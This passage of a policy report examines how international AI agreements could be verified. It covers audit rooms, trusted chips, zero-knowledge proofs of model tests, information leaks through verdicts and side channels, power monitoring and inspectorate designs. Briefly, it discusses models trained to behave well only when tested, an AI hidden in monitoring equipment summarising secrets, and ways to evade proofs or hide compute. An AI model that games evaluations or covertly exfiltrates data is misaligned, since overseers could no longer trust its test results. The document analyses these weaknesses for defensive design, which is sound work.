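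More layers make cheating harder to hide, but they may also make theft easier. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six layers had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation and a 5 per cent chance of leaking an important secret. If these chances were independent, the six together would have a 98 per cent chance of detecting the violation and a 26 per cent chance of leaking at least one secret. Negotiators should therefore consider both the detection benefit and the leak risk of each extra layer.

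### What engineers have built

Engineers have tested some of the parts. MIRI reports that Ulyssean produced prototype network taps in 2025, as did Amodo, a hardware design firm, in 2026. Taps are already common in business. Cankaya notes that the operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange used 60 devices to copy and record trading traffic, although that system was not designed to resist a hostile government.

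Researchers at Rice University used a programmable network switch to remove hidden messages from the timing and address labels of data. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need the same function built into fixed circuits, which nobody has made. Another project, TrustGuard, is more like the audit room's exit, because its small checking circuit holds back an untrusted processor's output until it has verified the calculation. The designers tested it in simulation and built a prototype, but assumed everyone would trust the checking circuit.

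*Fides*, an open-source software testbed for these ideas, reports second-hand that Amodo assessed 17 areas of engineering work and rated four as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one as uncertain. Those ratings add up to 18, so at least one figure is wrong, but most of the work was evidently far from finished.

Harack and colleagues think that engineers could design and install monitoring equipment outside the chips in as little as several months of concentrated effort, but that a full system would take a few years. Cankaya has not yet settled some basic questions, including how to install the equipment securely, how to power it without creating a side channel, and where to put the verifier's end of the link. The audit room also needs a test in which a hostile team supplies one of the computers and tries to get a secret out. None of the experiments Cankaya lists has included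 such a test.

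## Trusted chips and cryptographic proofs

A company that won't allow a rival's computers in its building can still let inspectors check a secret model in two other ways. It can run the check in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that hides data from the machine's operator and reports which software was loaded. Or it can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. Glaser and colleagues adapted this kind of proof to verify nuclear warheads.

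Protected chips are nearly as fast as ordinary ones, but both sides have to trust the manufacturer. Cryptographic proofs don't require this trust, but producing one takes tens of times as much computing as running the model, and the ratio is far higher for training.

### Inside a protected chip

Whoever controls a computer's operating system can normally read everything in its memory, including a model's weights. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes the features that prevent this:

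- Isolation: the chip keeps all other software, including the software that manages the machine, out of the protected area.
- Memory encryption: the chip encrypts data before sending them to the separate memory chips, using a key that no software can read. Someone tapping the memory sees scrambled data, although the pattern of reads and writes remains visible.
- Measurement: the chip hashes each piece of software as it loads, so an altered program produces a different hash.
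- A signed report: the chip lists the hashes and adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The manufacturer builds a unique key into each chip and certifies that it belongs to a genuine one.

A frontier model needs many AI chips, so the protection has to cover all of them and the connections between them. Nvidia's H100 has a protected mode with its own key and can exchange encrypted data with the main processor. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites tests in which this mode reduced an H100's output by 2.9 per cent when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4 per cent when it handled one.

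### Testing a model the inspectors never see

Suppose the monitoring body wants to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons. The company will not hand over the weights, and the body will not hand over the questions. A protected chip could keep both secret:

1. Both sides read the source code of a test program that can output only "pass" or "fail". Each side compiles it and gets the same hash.
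2. The company starts the program in the protected area. Each side sends a new random number, which the chip includes in its signed report so that nobody can reuse an old one.
3. Both sides check the signature, the hash and the version of the chip's built-in software, since older versions may have known flaws.
4. The company then sends the key to its encrypted weights, and the body sends the key to its encrypted questions. Only the protected area can read these keys.
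5. The program checks that the weights match the hash of the model the company declared, runs the test and releases a signed verdict.

The report shows which program the chip loaded, but not whether that program is any good. The hash also has to cover every setting that affects the result. If it left out the setting that selects the model, the company could switch to a weaker model without changing the hash. Gloria Z notes that the security firm Trail of Bits stressed this type of gap in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. Both sides must also be able to rebuild exactly the same program from its source code, which is difficult because the software that runs frontier models is large and often secret.

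### Chip makers, their governments and the owner of the building

Anyone who obtains a chip's secret key, or persuades the manufacturer to certify a false one, can sign a report about a test that never took place. The main manufacturers of these chips, AMD, Intel and Nvidia, are American, so a Chinese inspector checking an American company would have to trust that the US government had not obtained a false certificate from one of them. If the chip were Chinese, the company would worry about a hidden function that copied its model weights.

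Using one chip from each country and accepting only matching verdicts would stop either government from forging a passing verdict. But the company would have to load its weights onto the rival country's chip, so it would still need guards and control over everything that left the room. Cankaya's audit room provides both without relying on a shared chip.

Physical possession is a further problem because manufacturers designed the protection mainly to stop malicious software and dishonest system administrators. According to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an analysis by the technology consultancy noze, Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the attacks the H100's protection is meant to stop. A cloud company can deter such attacks with cameras and locked cages, but under an AI agreement the attacker may own the building. Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 that researchers had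 documented numerous attacks on trusted execution environments, including some that break the privacy of AI services built on them.

The machine's location therefore determines which side bears the risk. The company could attack the machine to read the questions or forge a passing result if it is kept in the company's building. If it is kept at the monitoring body's headquarters, a dishonest inspector could attack it to obtain the weights.

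Even a truthful report covers only one protected area. The same machine could run a second, unreported one, and other machines could do undeclared work. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and 1 per cent of its capacity is hidden. The hidden share would take about 116 days to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the stricter threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. Detecting this would take power readings, network monitoring or random challenges to the chips.

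Gloria Z is still hopeful because companies have a commercial reason to improve these environments, which Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use to reassure customers about privacy. Open chip designs would also let rival states examine the security circuits. But she acknowledges that a company gains little by protecting a commercial product against a hostile government. For now, the technology suits agreements between states that trust the same manufacturers, and it could add protection inside a guarded room.

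### Proving a test score

A zero-knowledge proof lets the company use its own computers without the monitoring body having to trust them. Suppose an agreement requires a model to recognise dangerous requests. The test gives the model 1,000 requests and asks for a one-word answer to each, "safe" or "dangerous". The company claims that its model gets at least 900 right.

The company first publishes a commitment to the weights. The monitoring body then chooses the questions, so the company cannot adjust the committed model to suit them. The company runs the model and records the intermediate results. Its software turns the calculation into equations, such as one setting each output of a layer equal to the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by its weight. The proof shows that the company knows weights matching the commitment and intermediate results satisfying every equation, and that at least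 900 answers match the answer key.

The monitoring body can check the proof without repeating the calculation. Most of a model's work is multiplying numbers and adding up the results. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that a method called sumcheck lets a verifier check such sums by asking about random points.

As a small example, suppose the company has committed to four secret numbers, 3, 4, 5 and 10, and claims they add up to 22. The formula g(x, y) = 3 + 2x + y + 4xy produces the four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1.

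1. The company adds the formula's values for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 7 + 8x. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, and gets 7 + 15 = 22, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5, which gives 7 + 40 = 47. The company puts x = 5 into its original formula and sends 13 + 21y. The verifier tries y = 0 and y = 1, and gets 13 + 34 = 47.
3. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 2, which gives 13 + 42 = 55. The company uses its commitment to prove that g(5, 2) really is 55.

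If the company claimed a total of 23, it would have to send a false formula in step 1, such as 7 + 9x. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula almost certainly gives the wrong value at a random x. The company would then need another false formula in step 2, and the last check would almost certainly expose it. Real systems choose x from so many possible values that the chance of a false total passing is negligible. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a million terms needs only 20 rounds.

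This simple version leaks information, because the verifier learns from 7 + 8x that the first two numbers add up to 7. A zero-knowledge version hides the messages with random numbers, much as the random marbles hid the contents of the bags.

### What proofs cost in 2026

*zkLLM* (2024) took 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens (word fragments). Newer systems are much faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is closest to the test-score example because it proves how well a committed model performs on inputs an auditor chooses. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) handles models with about 32 billion weights.

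FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November, handles the largest model of the four, Llama 4 Maverick. The model has 401 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion of them for each token, so the proof takes much less computation than it would if the model used them all. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

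| System | Largest model, in weights | Proving time on one AI chip | Seconds per token | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *zkLLM* (2024) | 13 billion | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | 0.39 | Yes |
| *zkLLMPoT* (2026) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | 0.26 | Yes |
| *Sable* (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 0.02 | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion | 221 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 0.01 | Yes |

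The systems ran on different chips and prove slightly different things, so the table is only a rough comparison. The figure for *zkLLMPoT* is the sum of separate measurements of each operation on artificial data. The start-up Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion weights, but noze notes that as of August Attestable had not disclosed its proof system, so outsiders could not assess the system's security.

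Proving still takes far more computation than running the model. Solberg measured 41 to 50 times as much for *Sable*, and Song puts the figure for FlashProve at 71 to 93 times. That may be practical for an inspection. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove the answers to 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each in about two and a half hours. It could prove 300 randomly chosen requests of that length, enough to limit cheating to about 1 per cent, in 46 minutes.

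FlashProve suits tests with one-word answers because its standard proof covers only the next token after a passage of text. An optional setting covers every token of a longer reply, but by a looser standard. Anthropic describes the system as proving that a model produced a particular reply. Also hiding the individual answers would need an additional proof that compared them with the answer key and revealed only the result.

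Training is much harder to prove. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the model takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving every step of a 90-day training run on the same number of chips would take almost 250 years.

Some systems save time by revealing more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to produce a *zkLLM* proof for the same model. But the method's proofs show the verifier some of the weights and intermediate results. Each *Sable* proof also reveals a little, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a secret model's weights. He therefore recommends *Sable*, as built, only for models whose weights are already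 public.

FlashProve avoids this leak. Its designers used a proof-checking program to confirm the mathematics behind its security, but they checked the software that produces the proofs only by testing it, so a programming error could still cause a leak.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof about a committed model does not show that the company uses that model. The company could prove the score of a cautious model and serve customers a different one. Proving that randomly chosen replies to customers came from the committed model would help, but it would not reveal a model that the company runs secretly for its own staff.

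The model in the proof also differs from the one in use. FlashProve and *Sable* prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, to avoid the rounding differences that make AI chips' results hard to reproduce. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version chooses a different next token from the original in 7 to 9 per cent of cases. Test scores may change less, as *Sable*'s versions of two models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. But a model close to the pass mark could pass in one version and fail in the other.

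Song's FlashProve-Next records the service as it normally runs and proves random pieces of the calculation. With its default settings, however, a company could get almost half of the calculation wrong and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples and more computation. Song has proved complete replies at the default settings only for a model with 600 million weights.

A proof also does not show that the chips are as busy as the company claims. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a company fills a large model with weights, such as zeros, that make most of the calculation unnecessary. The proof is valid because the replies come from the committed weights, but the company could declare that its chips were running the large model and use the spare capacity for banned training.

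A proof also can't make up for a bad test. In the example, the proof would still be correct if the model recognised a dangerous request and answered it anyway, if the questions were too easy, or if the company had trained the model to behave well whenever it appeared to be taking a test.

The company also has to see the questions to produce the proof. It could train later models on them, so the monitoring body would need new questions each time. A protected chip can keep the questions secret, which makes it better for tests about weapons, where the questions may be dangerous.

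### Tests that need an outside judge

Marking one-word answers is an ordinary calculation, but some tests depend on an outside source of information, which computer scientists call an oracle. An example is an expert who judges whether a model's instructions for making a toxin would work. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* proves that no method can verify every claim that depends on an oracle without revealing the secret, even if the verifier does at least as much work as the original calculation.

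To show why, it gives the example of a drug company that wants to convince a buyer that its secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. Suppose a method could convince the buyer without revealing the molecule. A fraudster could choose a random molecule, invent passing results for every test, and otherwise follow the method. To catch him, the buyer would have to ask the laboratory about that molecule, which means learning its structure. So any method that catches the fraudster must also reveal an honest company's molecule.

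The proof assumes that the test results are as unpredictable as random numbers. It therefore rules out a private check that works for every test, but one might still be possible for a test with more regular results.

The outside judge could avoid the problem by signing each answer. The laboratory would test the molecule and sign the results, and the company would prove to the buyer that it holds signed results showing a pass, without revealing the molecule. For an AI test, a panel of experts could mark the model's replies and sign the marks, and the monitoring body would learn only that the total was high enough. But the panel would see the replies, and a member working for a rival could pass them on for distillation. Both states would also have to trust the panel to mark honestly.

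### Secrets that must last for years

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

The companies consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public and say they do not affect the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They did not name the affected systems and are keeping their methods secret.

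*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. This matters for any plan that sends encrypted weights or training records to a neutral data centre, as Harack and colleagues propose. A rival could record the transfer and decrypt it later. By then the weights might be obsolete, but a training method could still be useful.

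Keeping the data inside the company's building avoids this danger. No future discovery could recover a two-terabyte model from a 256-bit hash commitment either, because 256 bits cannot hold that much information. But if someone found a way to produce two files with the same hash, a company could replace the model it had committed to with another.

*zkLLM* relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. *Sable* and FlashProve use hash functions, and Xia and colleagues think such systems will probably withstand quantum computers. A rival state might still hesitate to trust American assurances about which cryptography is safe, because the companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and the public cannot examine them.

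Post-quantum designs can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that an AI model had helped find a significant weakness in HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, although the discovery did not affect any system in use. A monitoring body would therefore need to be able to replace its cryptography, which would be difficult with keys built into chips or with the fixed circuits that Cankaya wants for his hashing devices. The NSA has similarly warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

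## How much a permitted answer can leak

Even if nobody breaks the cryptography, a monitoring system has to release some information, because a verdict that gave the verifier no information would be useless. The equipment that produces the verdict may also leak slightly more than it should. The harm from a small leak depends mainly on the size of the secret.

### Large weights and small methods

Suppose a thief had a hidden link out of a data centre that carried 5,000 bits a second. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte (eight bits) each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Copying it over that link would take 1.6 billion seconds, or about 51 years.

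| Secret | Size | Time to leave at 5 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Model with one trillion weights | 1 terabyte | 51 years |
| Model with 70 billion weights | 70 gigabytes | 3.5 years |
| Training software (50,000 lines of 40 characters) | 2 megabytes | 53 minutes |
| Description of a training method | 100 kilobytes | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.05 seconds |

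Limits on bandwidth therefore protect weights far better than know-how. If an unreleased model with a trillion weights stayed ahead of free alternatives for seven months, a thief would need more than 400 kilobits a second to copy all the weights in that time. Preventing the description of the training method from leaking for ten years would require a limit of about nine bits an hour.

Encryption keys are the smallest secrets in the table, but a key is worth as much as the model itself to a rival that has already copied the encrypted weights. A company should therefore keep these keys out of any room that contains the verifier's computers.

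A device can leak only what it handles. A computer that reruns a customer's request has the model's weights and some settings, while one that reruns part of a training run also has the training code and data. The device would still have to pick out the valuable part, but a capable AI model hidden in it could do that and write a summary.

### Verdicts as a channel

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026), a paper on proving that a person wrote a text, calculates the minimum an accept-or-reject check must reveal. If half of all claims are false, and the check passes every honest claim and 1 per cent of false ones, each decision must reveal at least 0.95 of a bit. Under an AI agreement, nearly every verdict would probably be a pass, so an honest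 verdict would reveal less. If 99 per cent were passes, it would reveal 0.08 of a bit on average.

A hostile verifier could extract more information from the same verdicts by rigging the computer that issues them to encode a secret in the pattern of passes and failures. With 10,000 verdicts a day, the pattern could carry at most 3.65 million bits a year, or about 456 kilobytes. That is enough for four descriptions of training methods, but sending the trillion-weight model would take more than two million years.

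To send that much, the computer would have to fail about half of all requests, which the company would notice at once. Suppose the two sides agree that more than ten failures in a day will stop the system. The computer would then have to encode its message by choosing which verdicts fail. There are about 2.7 × 10<sup>33</sup> ways to choose ten verdicts out of 10,000, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 111, so the computer could send about 111 bits a day, or 5 kilobytes a year. Including days with fewer than ten failures adds almost nothing to the total.

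The calculation also shows that a limit on failures can let out more information than MIRI's count of one bit per deliberate failure. That count is correct for a single verdict, but a computer that can choose which ten of 10,000 verdicts to spoil sends about 11 bits per failure.

The limit also has to allow for technical faults. If one check in 1,000 failed this way, there would be ten faults on an average day and more than ten on about 42 per cent of days. A limit of 20 would stop the system less than once a year but would nearly double the possible leak. Reporting less often is a better way to reduce the leak.

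| What the verifier receives | Most it could carry in a year |
|---|---|
| 10,000 separate verdicts a day, any number of failures | 456 kilobytes |
| 10,000 separate verdicts a day, up to 20 failures | 9.3 kilobytes |
| 10,000 separate verdicts a day, up to ten failures | 5.1 kilobytes |
| The number of failures each day, from zero to ten | 158 bytes |
| One pass or fail for the whole day | 46 bytes |

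With a daily total, the verifier would not know which request had failed until the two sides investigated. That seems a small drawback, since the total would cut the leak to about a thirtieth.

Cross-checking reduces the leak further. The groups of computers in Cankaya's audit room have to agree before a verdict leaves, so a rigged computer cannot invent a failure and can only block the verdict by disagreeing. Genuine failures no longer count towards the limit, because the company's own computers have confirmed them. The two sides can then set a much stricter limit on unexplained disagreements. If the company could demand a replacement computer after 20 such disagreements in a year, a rigged computer could send at most about 375 bits, or 47 bytes. This is far too little for a training method but enough for one encryption key.

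All these figures assume that the timing of a verdict carries no information. If a rigged computer could release each verdict at any of 1,000 distinguishable moments, the timing would carry about ten times as much information as the verdict itself. Releasing verdicts in batches at fixed times would remove this problem.

### When the verifier chooses the questions

A bit of information is worth more to a thief who can choose the question it answers. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body, in which an AI auditor reads private files inside a trusted execution environment. The verifier asks the auditor questions in ordinary language, and the auditor may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Rowstron tested the prototype on the code behind 21 computer science papers, asking, for example,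 whether the code implemented the system the paper described.

A hostile verifier could instead ask whether the first bit of a secret key was 1, then ask about the second bit, and so on. Rowstron's defence is to limit each session to 40 questions. Each reply is one of four possibilities and so carries at most two bits, which means a session can reveal at most 80 bits. That is too little for a 256-bit key, but four sessions could be enough in theory, or seven if the only possible replies were "true" and "false".

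Extracting know-how may take fewer questions than extracting a key. A rival laboratory that had narrowed a competitor's method down to 1,000 possibilities could identify it with ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions. For an AI agreement, controlling which questions are asked therefore matters at least as much as limiting their number. MIRI suggests using a simple computer that can check whether both sides have signed a program before it runs, which would let the company refuse to sign a program that would extract information about its methods.

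MIRI also wants inspectors to be able to re-examine old records with newer software, so that a cheat cannot know which tricks will keep working. Each new examination produces more answers about the same data, so a limit on leakage should cover the whole time the company keeps the data, not just one day or session.

The 80-bit limit covers only what reaches the verifier. Rowstron's prototype can also send parts of the private files to an outside AI service, because the small models that fit inside the protected environment reason less well. An AI company would be very unlikely to agree to send its training code to a competitor's model. Rowstron expects protected AI chips to remove the need for an outside service, but both sides would then have to trust the makers of those chips.

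### The kilobit estimate for side channels

In May 2026 Cankaya estimated for MIRI that defences added to a guarded data centre could limit leaks through side channels to single-digit kilobits per second. He based the estimate on a three-week survey of published research and did not build or test the defences. He expects governments to want a prototype that a hostile team has attacked before they rely on such defences.

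The estimate rests on a formula from information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem:

C = B log<sub>2</sub>(1 + S/N)

C is the most information a channel can carry, in bits per second. B is the width of the frequency range it uses, in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by the strength of the noise. Shielding weakens the signal, and jamming adds noise. To limit a channel one billion hertz wide to one kilobit per second, the defender has to keep the signal below about a millionth of the strength of the noise. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion, but that is hard to achieve with racks of AI chips because they need openings for air, power and cables.

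Cankaya was concerned mainly with cheating by the inspected party. A few kilobits a second is of little use for that, because groups of chips that train a model together have to exchange far more, but it would be plenty for stealing a training method. The audit room therefore needs a much stricter limit. MIRI leaves open how much leakage from faults and repeated checks would be acceptable there.

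A limit for each group of machines is also weaker than a limit for the whole site. MIRI's example puts a protective boundary around eight racks, which hold 576 chips. The company in Country A, with 60,000 chips, would have about 104 such groups. If each leaked 5 kilobits a second, together they would leak 520 kilobits a second. Each group could hold a full copy of the company's model, so if they leaked different parts of it, a trillion weights could leak in about six months instead of 51 years.

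### What schedules and power use reveal

The number of bits in an answer does not measure what a rival can work out by combining that answer with other information. Daley points out that a series of routine compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and records of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could combine these reports and records with public information, and study the stored data again years later with better AI.

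Suppose a data centre's power use stays high and steady for 90 days, drops for two weeks, and then rises and falls with the working day. A rival could reasonably guess that the company had trained a model, tested it and released it to customers. If the next steady period lasted 120 days on the same chips, the rival could guess that the new model had taken a third more computing.

Experiments suggest that such guesses would often be right about the type of work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used the power, temperature and activity readings built into Nvidia chips to sort the chips' work into training, running a model, and tasks unrelated to AI, with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Built-in readings pass through software that the operator controls, so *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes an external probe on the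 power supply of a single chip. The probe recorded 1,610 samples, 680 of them from attempts at deception. According to *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp identified training from the current a chip drew with 97 per cent accuracy, even for model families new to their software.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training* calls its readings privacy-preserving because they do not include weights, training data or settings. The readings do keep the content of the work private, but they still show when a company is training and for how long. Another method compares a chip's activity with recorded signatures of the work the company has declared. Signatures detailed enough to tell two models apart would also show a rival when the company switched from one to the other.

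Power readings are much less informative about a company that is trying to deceive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the largest amount of hidden computing that a power record cannot rule out. For Nvidia's A100 chips, the worst case was 116 per cent of declared capacity. A schedule that disguised hidden work by matching the expected energy use could conceal at least 41 per cent. The figure fell to 5.9 per cent only under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the verifier repeat the declared work.

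Continuous power readings would reveal an honest company's schedule to a rival, because the company has no reason to disguise its power use, while a cheating company could hide a good deal. The readings are not worth sharing unless the verifier can also repeat some of the work. A computer inside the building could instead read the meters and report only whether the readings matched the company's declaration.

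Delaying the reports would also protect schedules, but it would delay any warning. If the company reported every three months, a 90-day training run could finish before anyone outside heard of it. Daley argues that detecting a banned run after the company has trained and copied the model provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning. The company could instead send frequent reports to a sealed system that alerts the verifier only when something looks wrong, although a long period without alerts would still confirm that the company was doing what it had declared.

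The minimal-disclosure experiments that Daley cites covered only six narrow tasks. Even the broader tests he wants would not establish a firm upper limit on what a rival could infer, because nobody can list everything a rival already knows.

### What inspectors remember

No instrument can measure what a person takes away in memory. A one-page summary of a training method, 3,000 characters long, is 24,000 bits of plain text. Leaking it through verdicts limited to ten failures a day would take about seven months, while an inspector could read it in a few minutes. The number of bits also matters less for a person, who can leave out everything a fellow expert would already know.

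Uppsala University proposes an AI treaty organisation that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring and send inspectors when it detected something unusual. This would reduce the number of visits, but the remaining ones would happen when the monitoring data were not enough to establish what had happened, which is when inspectors would need to ask the most questions and see the most.

The limit on faults therefore also affects how much human inspectors learn. If every fault led to a visit, ten faults a day would keep inspectors in the building permanently. Repeating the check on other computers should settle many of these cases without anyone looking at the data. Rowstron's auditor writes a full record of its reasoning, encrypted so only the audited organisation can open it. A company could use that record to find an innocent explanation, then show the inspectors only the part they needed.

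## Rules on staff, records and political control

No instrument can control what an inspector remembers, so a monitoring body would need rules about whom it hires, whom its staff answer to and what happens to their notes. The rules would depend on the kind of body governments created, because some designs would let a rival's inspectors into the laboratory and others would admit no foreigners.

### Who inspects under past treaties

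Most inspectors in past arms control worked for one of the states in the agreement. Uppsala University's database of 99 verification mechanisms, from agreements dated 1959 to 2015, separates these inspectors from those who worked for an institution.

| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral agreements |
|---|---|---|
| The states themselves | 58 mechanisms (95%) | 20 mechanisms (53%) |
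| An international body | 3 mechanisms (5%) | 18 mechanisms (47%) |

The treaty created the body in about ten of the 18 multilateral cases, and in the rest the states used an existing one. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari explain that states use such bodies because two states can inspect each other, but a hundred cannot easily coordinate mutual inspections. They add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

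International bodies ran only 21 of the 99 mechanisms overall, but nine of the 13 used when one state suspected another of cheating. They tended to have access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other looked more closely at particular items. Close inspection is probably more dangerous for an AI laboratory, because a single file can contain a valuable training method.

The database is a limited guide to AI monitoring. It counts mechanisms rather than visits, so a procedure that nobody has used can count as much as one used every week. Agreements average about three mechanisms each, and those in the same agreement are not independent examples. The number of agreements is also uncertain, since one Uppsala article gives 31 and the other 33. The published figures do not show how often inspectors stole secrets under either arrangement.

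### A treaty inspectorate

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, the chemical weapons body. It would rely mainly on a global network for collecting data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked unusual or a member state asked for a visit.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual data should trigger an inspection automatically, because states rarely demand an inspection of a country that a great power protects. An automatic trigger would also make it harder for a state to invent an accusation just to get its inspectors into a laboratory. But a company's computing may look most unusual when its engineers are trying a new training method, so inspectors could arrive just when there was something new to steal. A rival that knew what triggered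 inspections might also cause one deliberately, for example by flooding the company's service with requests.

International staff have weaker ties to a rival government than that government's own officials do, but the body would bring together staff from many countries and files on many companies. Its rules would also need frequent revision. The chemical treaty's inspection procedures have changed little since 1997, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change substantially every six to 24 months. Each revision could close leaks, but it would also give states an opportunity to ask for more access.

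### Rivals inspecting each other

Under the 1987 missile treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. Each host knew which government the inspectors worked for and could treat them all as possible spies. Each government could also retaliate if the other abused its access, and neither had to send its secrets to an international archive.

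Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could count the chips going in and out without seeing the engineers' screens. However, they could not tell what the chips were computing, and someone could send a model out over a network or carry it out on a small drive. If inspectors had to go inside to find out, a rival country would have its own officials next to the technology it wanted.

*Who Watches?* recommends that near-term agreements start with bilateral government oversight of laboratories while states prepare an international inspectorate. This order makes sense for chip counts, but for deeper checks, two rivals would need protections like the sealed audit room from the start.

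### Certifying regulators

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of inspecting companies. Each country's own regulator would inspect its companies, and the international organisation would judge whether the regulator's rules and enforcement met an agreed standard. Other states could restrict trade with a country that failed.

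Belfield (2024) proposes a similar plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would monitor national regulators, and countries without a certified regulator could not import advanced chips. Belfield thinks this threat would be powerful because many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each item covered by nuclear export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. The last phase of the plan includes trial audits and inspections, so the agency would eventually enter data centres.

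Pure certification almost completely prevents foreign inspectors from obtaining laboratory technology. The regulator's files would still be a target, and reviewers might ask to see some of them to judge its work. The main drawback is that other states have to rely on a regulator whose government may be the one cheating. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight, and a report from a regulator loyal to its government may be little better than self-reporting.

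*Local detours on a narrow path* accepts that an independent regulator is unrealistic in China but considers a competent and transparent one plausible. Its example is nuclear power, where IAEA inspectors work alongside two Chinese agencies that sit within Party-led ministries. Because those international inspectors enter the plants, the example does not show that certification alone would satisfy a rival. China would have similar doubts about an American regulator whose government wanted American companies to stay ahead.

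The threat to withhold chips may also be weakening against China, where it matters most. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy because it was trying to build its own. He thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind. If he is right, the threat will keep some force for years, but nobody could use it against the United States.

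### Allied projects and deliberate sharing

Belfield also describes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. Excluding rivals would deny them official access, but they could still recruit someone who worked there. A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a partnership of allies, and each added member would give more people access. An allied project also could not confirm what China was doing. Belfield's proposal leaves agreements with adversaries to its final phase.

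Sharing technology with rivals would make some transfer a purpose of the arrangement. Belfield's International AI Agency would promote research and share benefits as well as monitor compliance. How much it transferred would depend on what it shared:

- Members who could only send questions to a model would receive neither its weights nor its training methods, although they could use the answers for distillation.
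- Members who received the weights could run and modify the model, and nobody could take it back.
- Members who helped to train the model would learn the methods and could use them in later models of their own.

Sharing a model gives states less reason to steal it. It also eases the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, since inspectors cannot shift the balance of power by revealing a method both sides know. But a state could accept the shared model and still try to steal a better one. Sharing also gives dangerous capabilities to more governments, so it suits medical or safety research better than models that can attack computer networks.

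### The case for having no body

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the United States might not need an international agreement if it kept its lead through strong export controls and very strong protection of model weights. It could then control frontier AI through its own laws, at least for a short time. There would be no foreign inspectors through whom laboratory technology could leak.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues for narrow talks and maximum pressure through export controls. He expects the Chinese government not to negotiate in good faith on AI safety.

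The case depends on the lead being large and lasting. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American model in early December. Guarding weights also does not stop someone from describing a training method, and better methods reduce the number of chips a rival needs. The approach would give China no assurance about American models, so China would have strong reason to keep racing.

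Export controls and good security would still be useful alongside a monitoring body. They would give more time to test the body's equipment, and a company with good security would be better prepared to receive inspectors.

### Choosing and refusing inspectors

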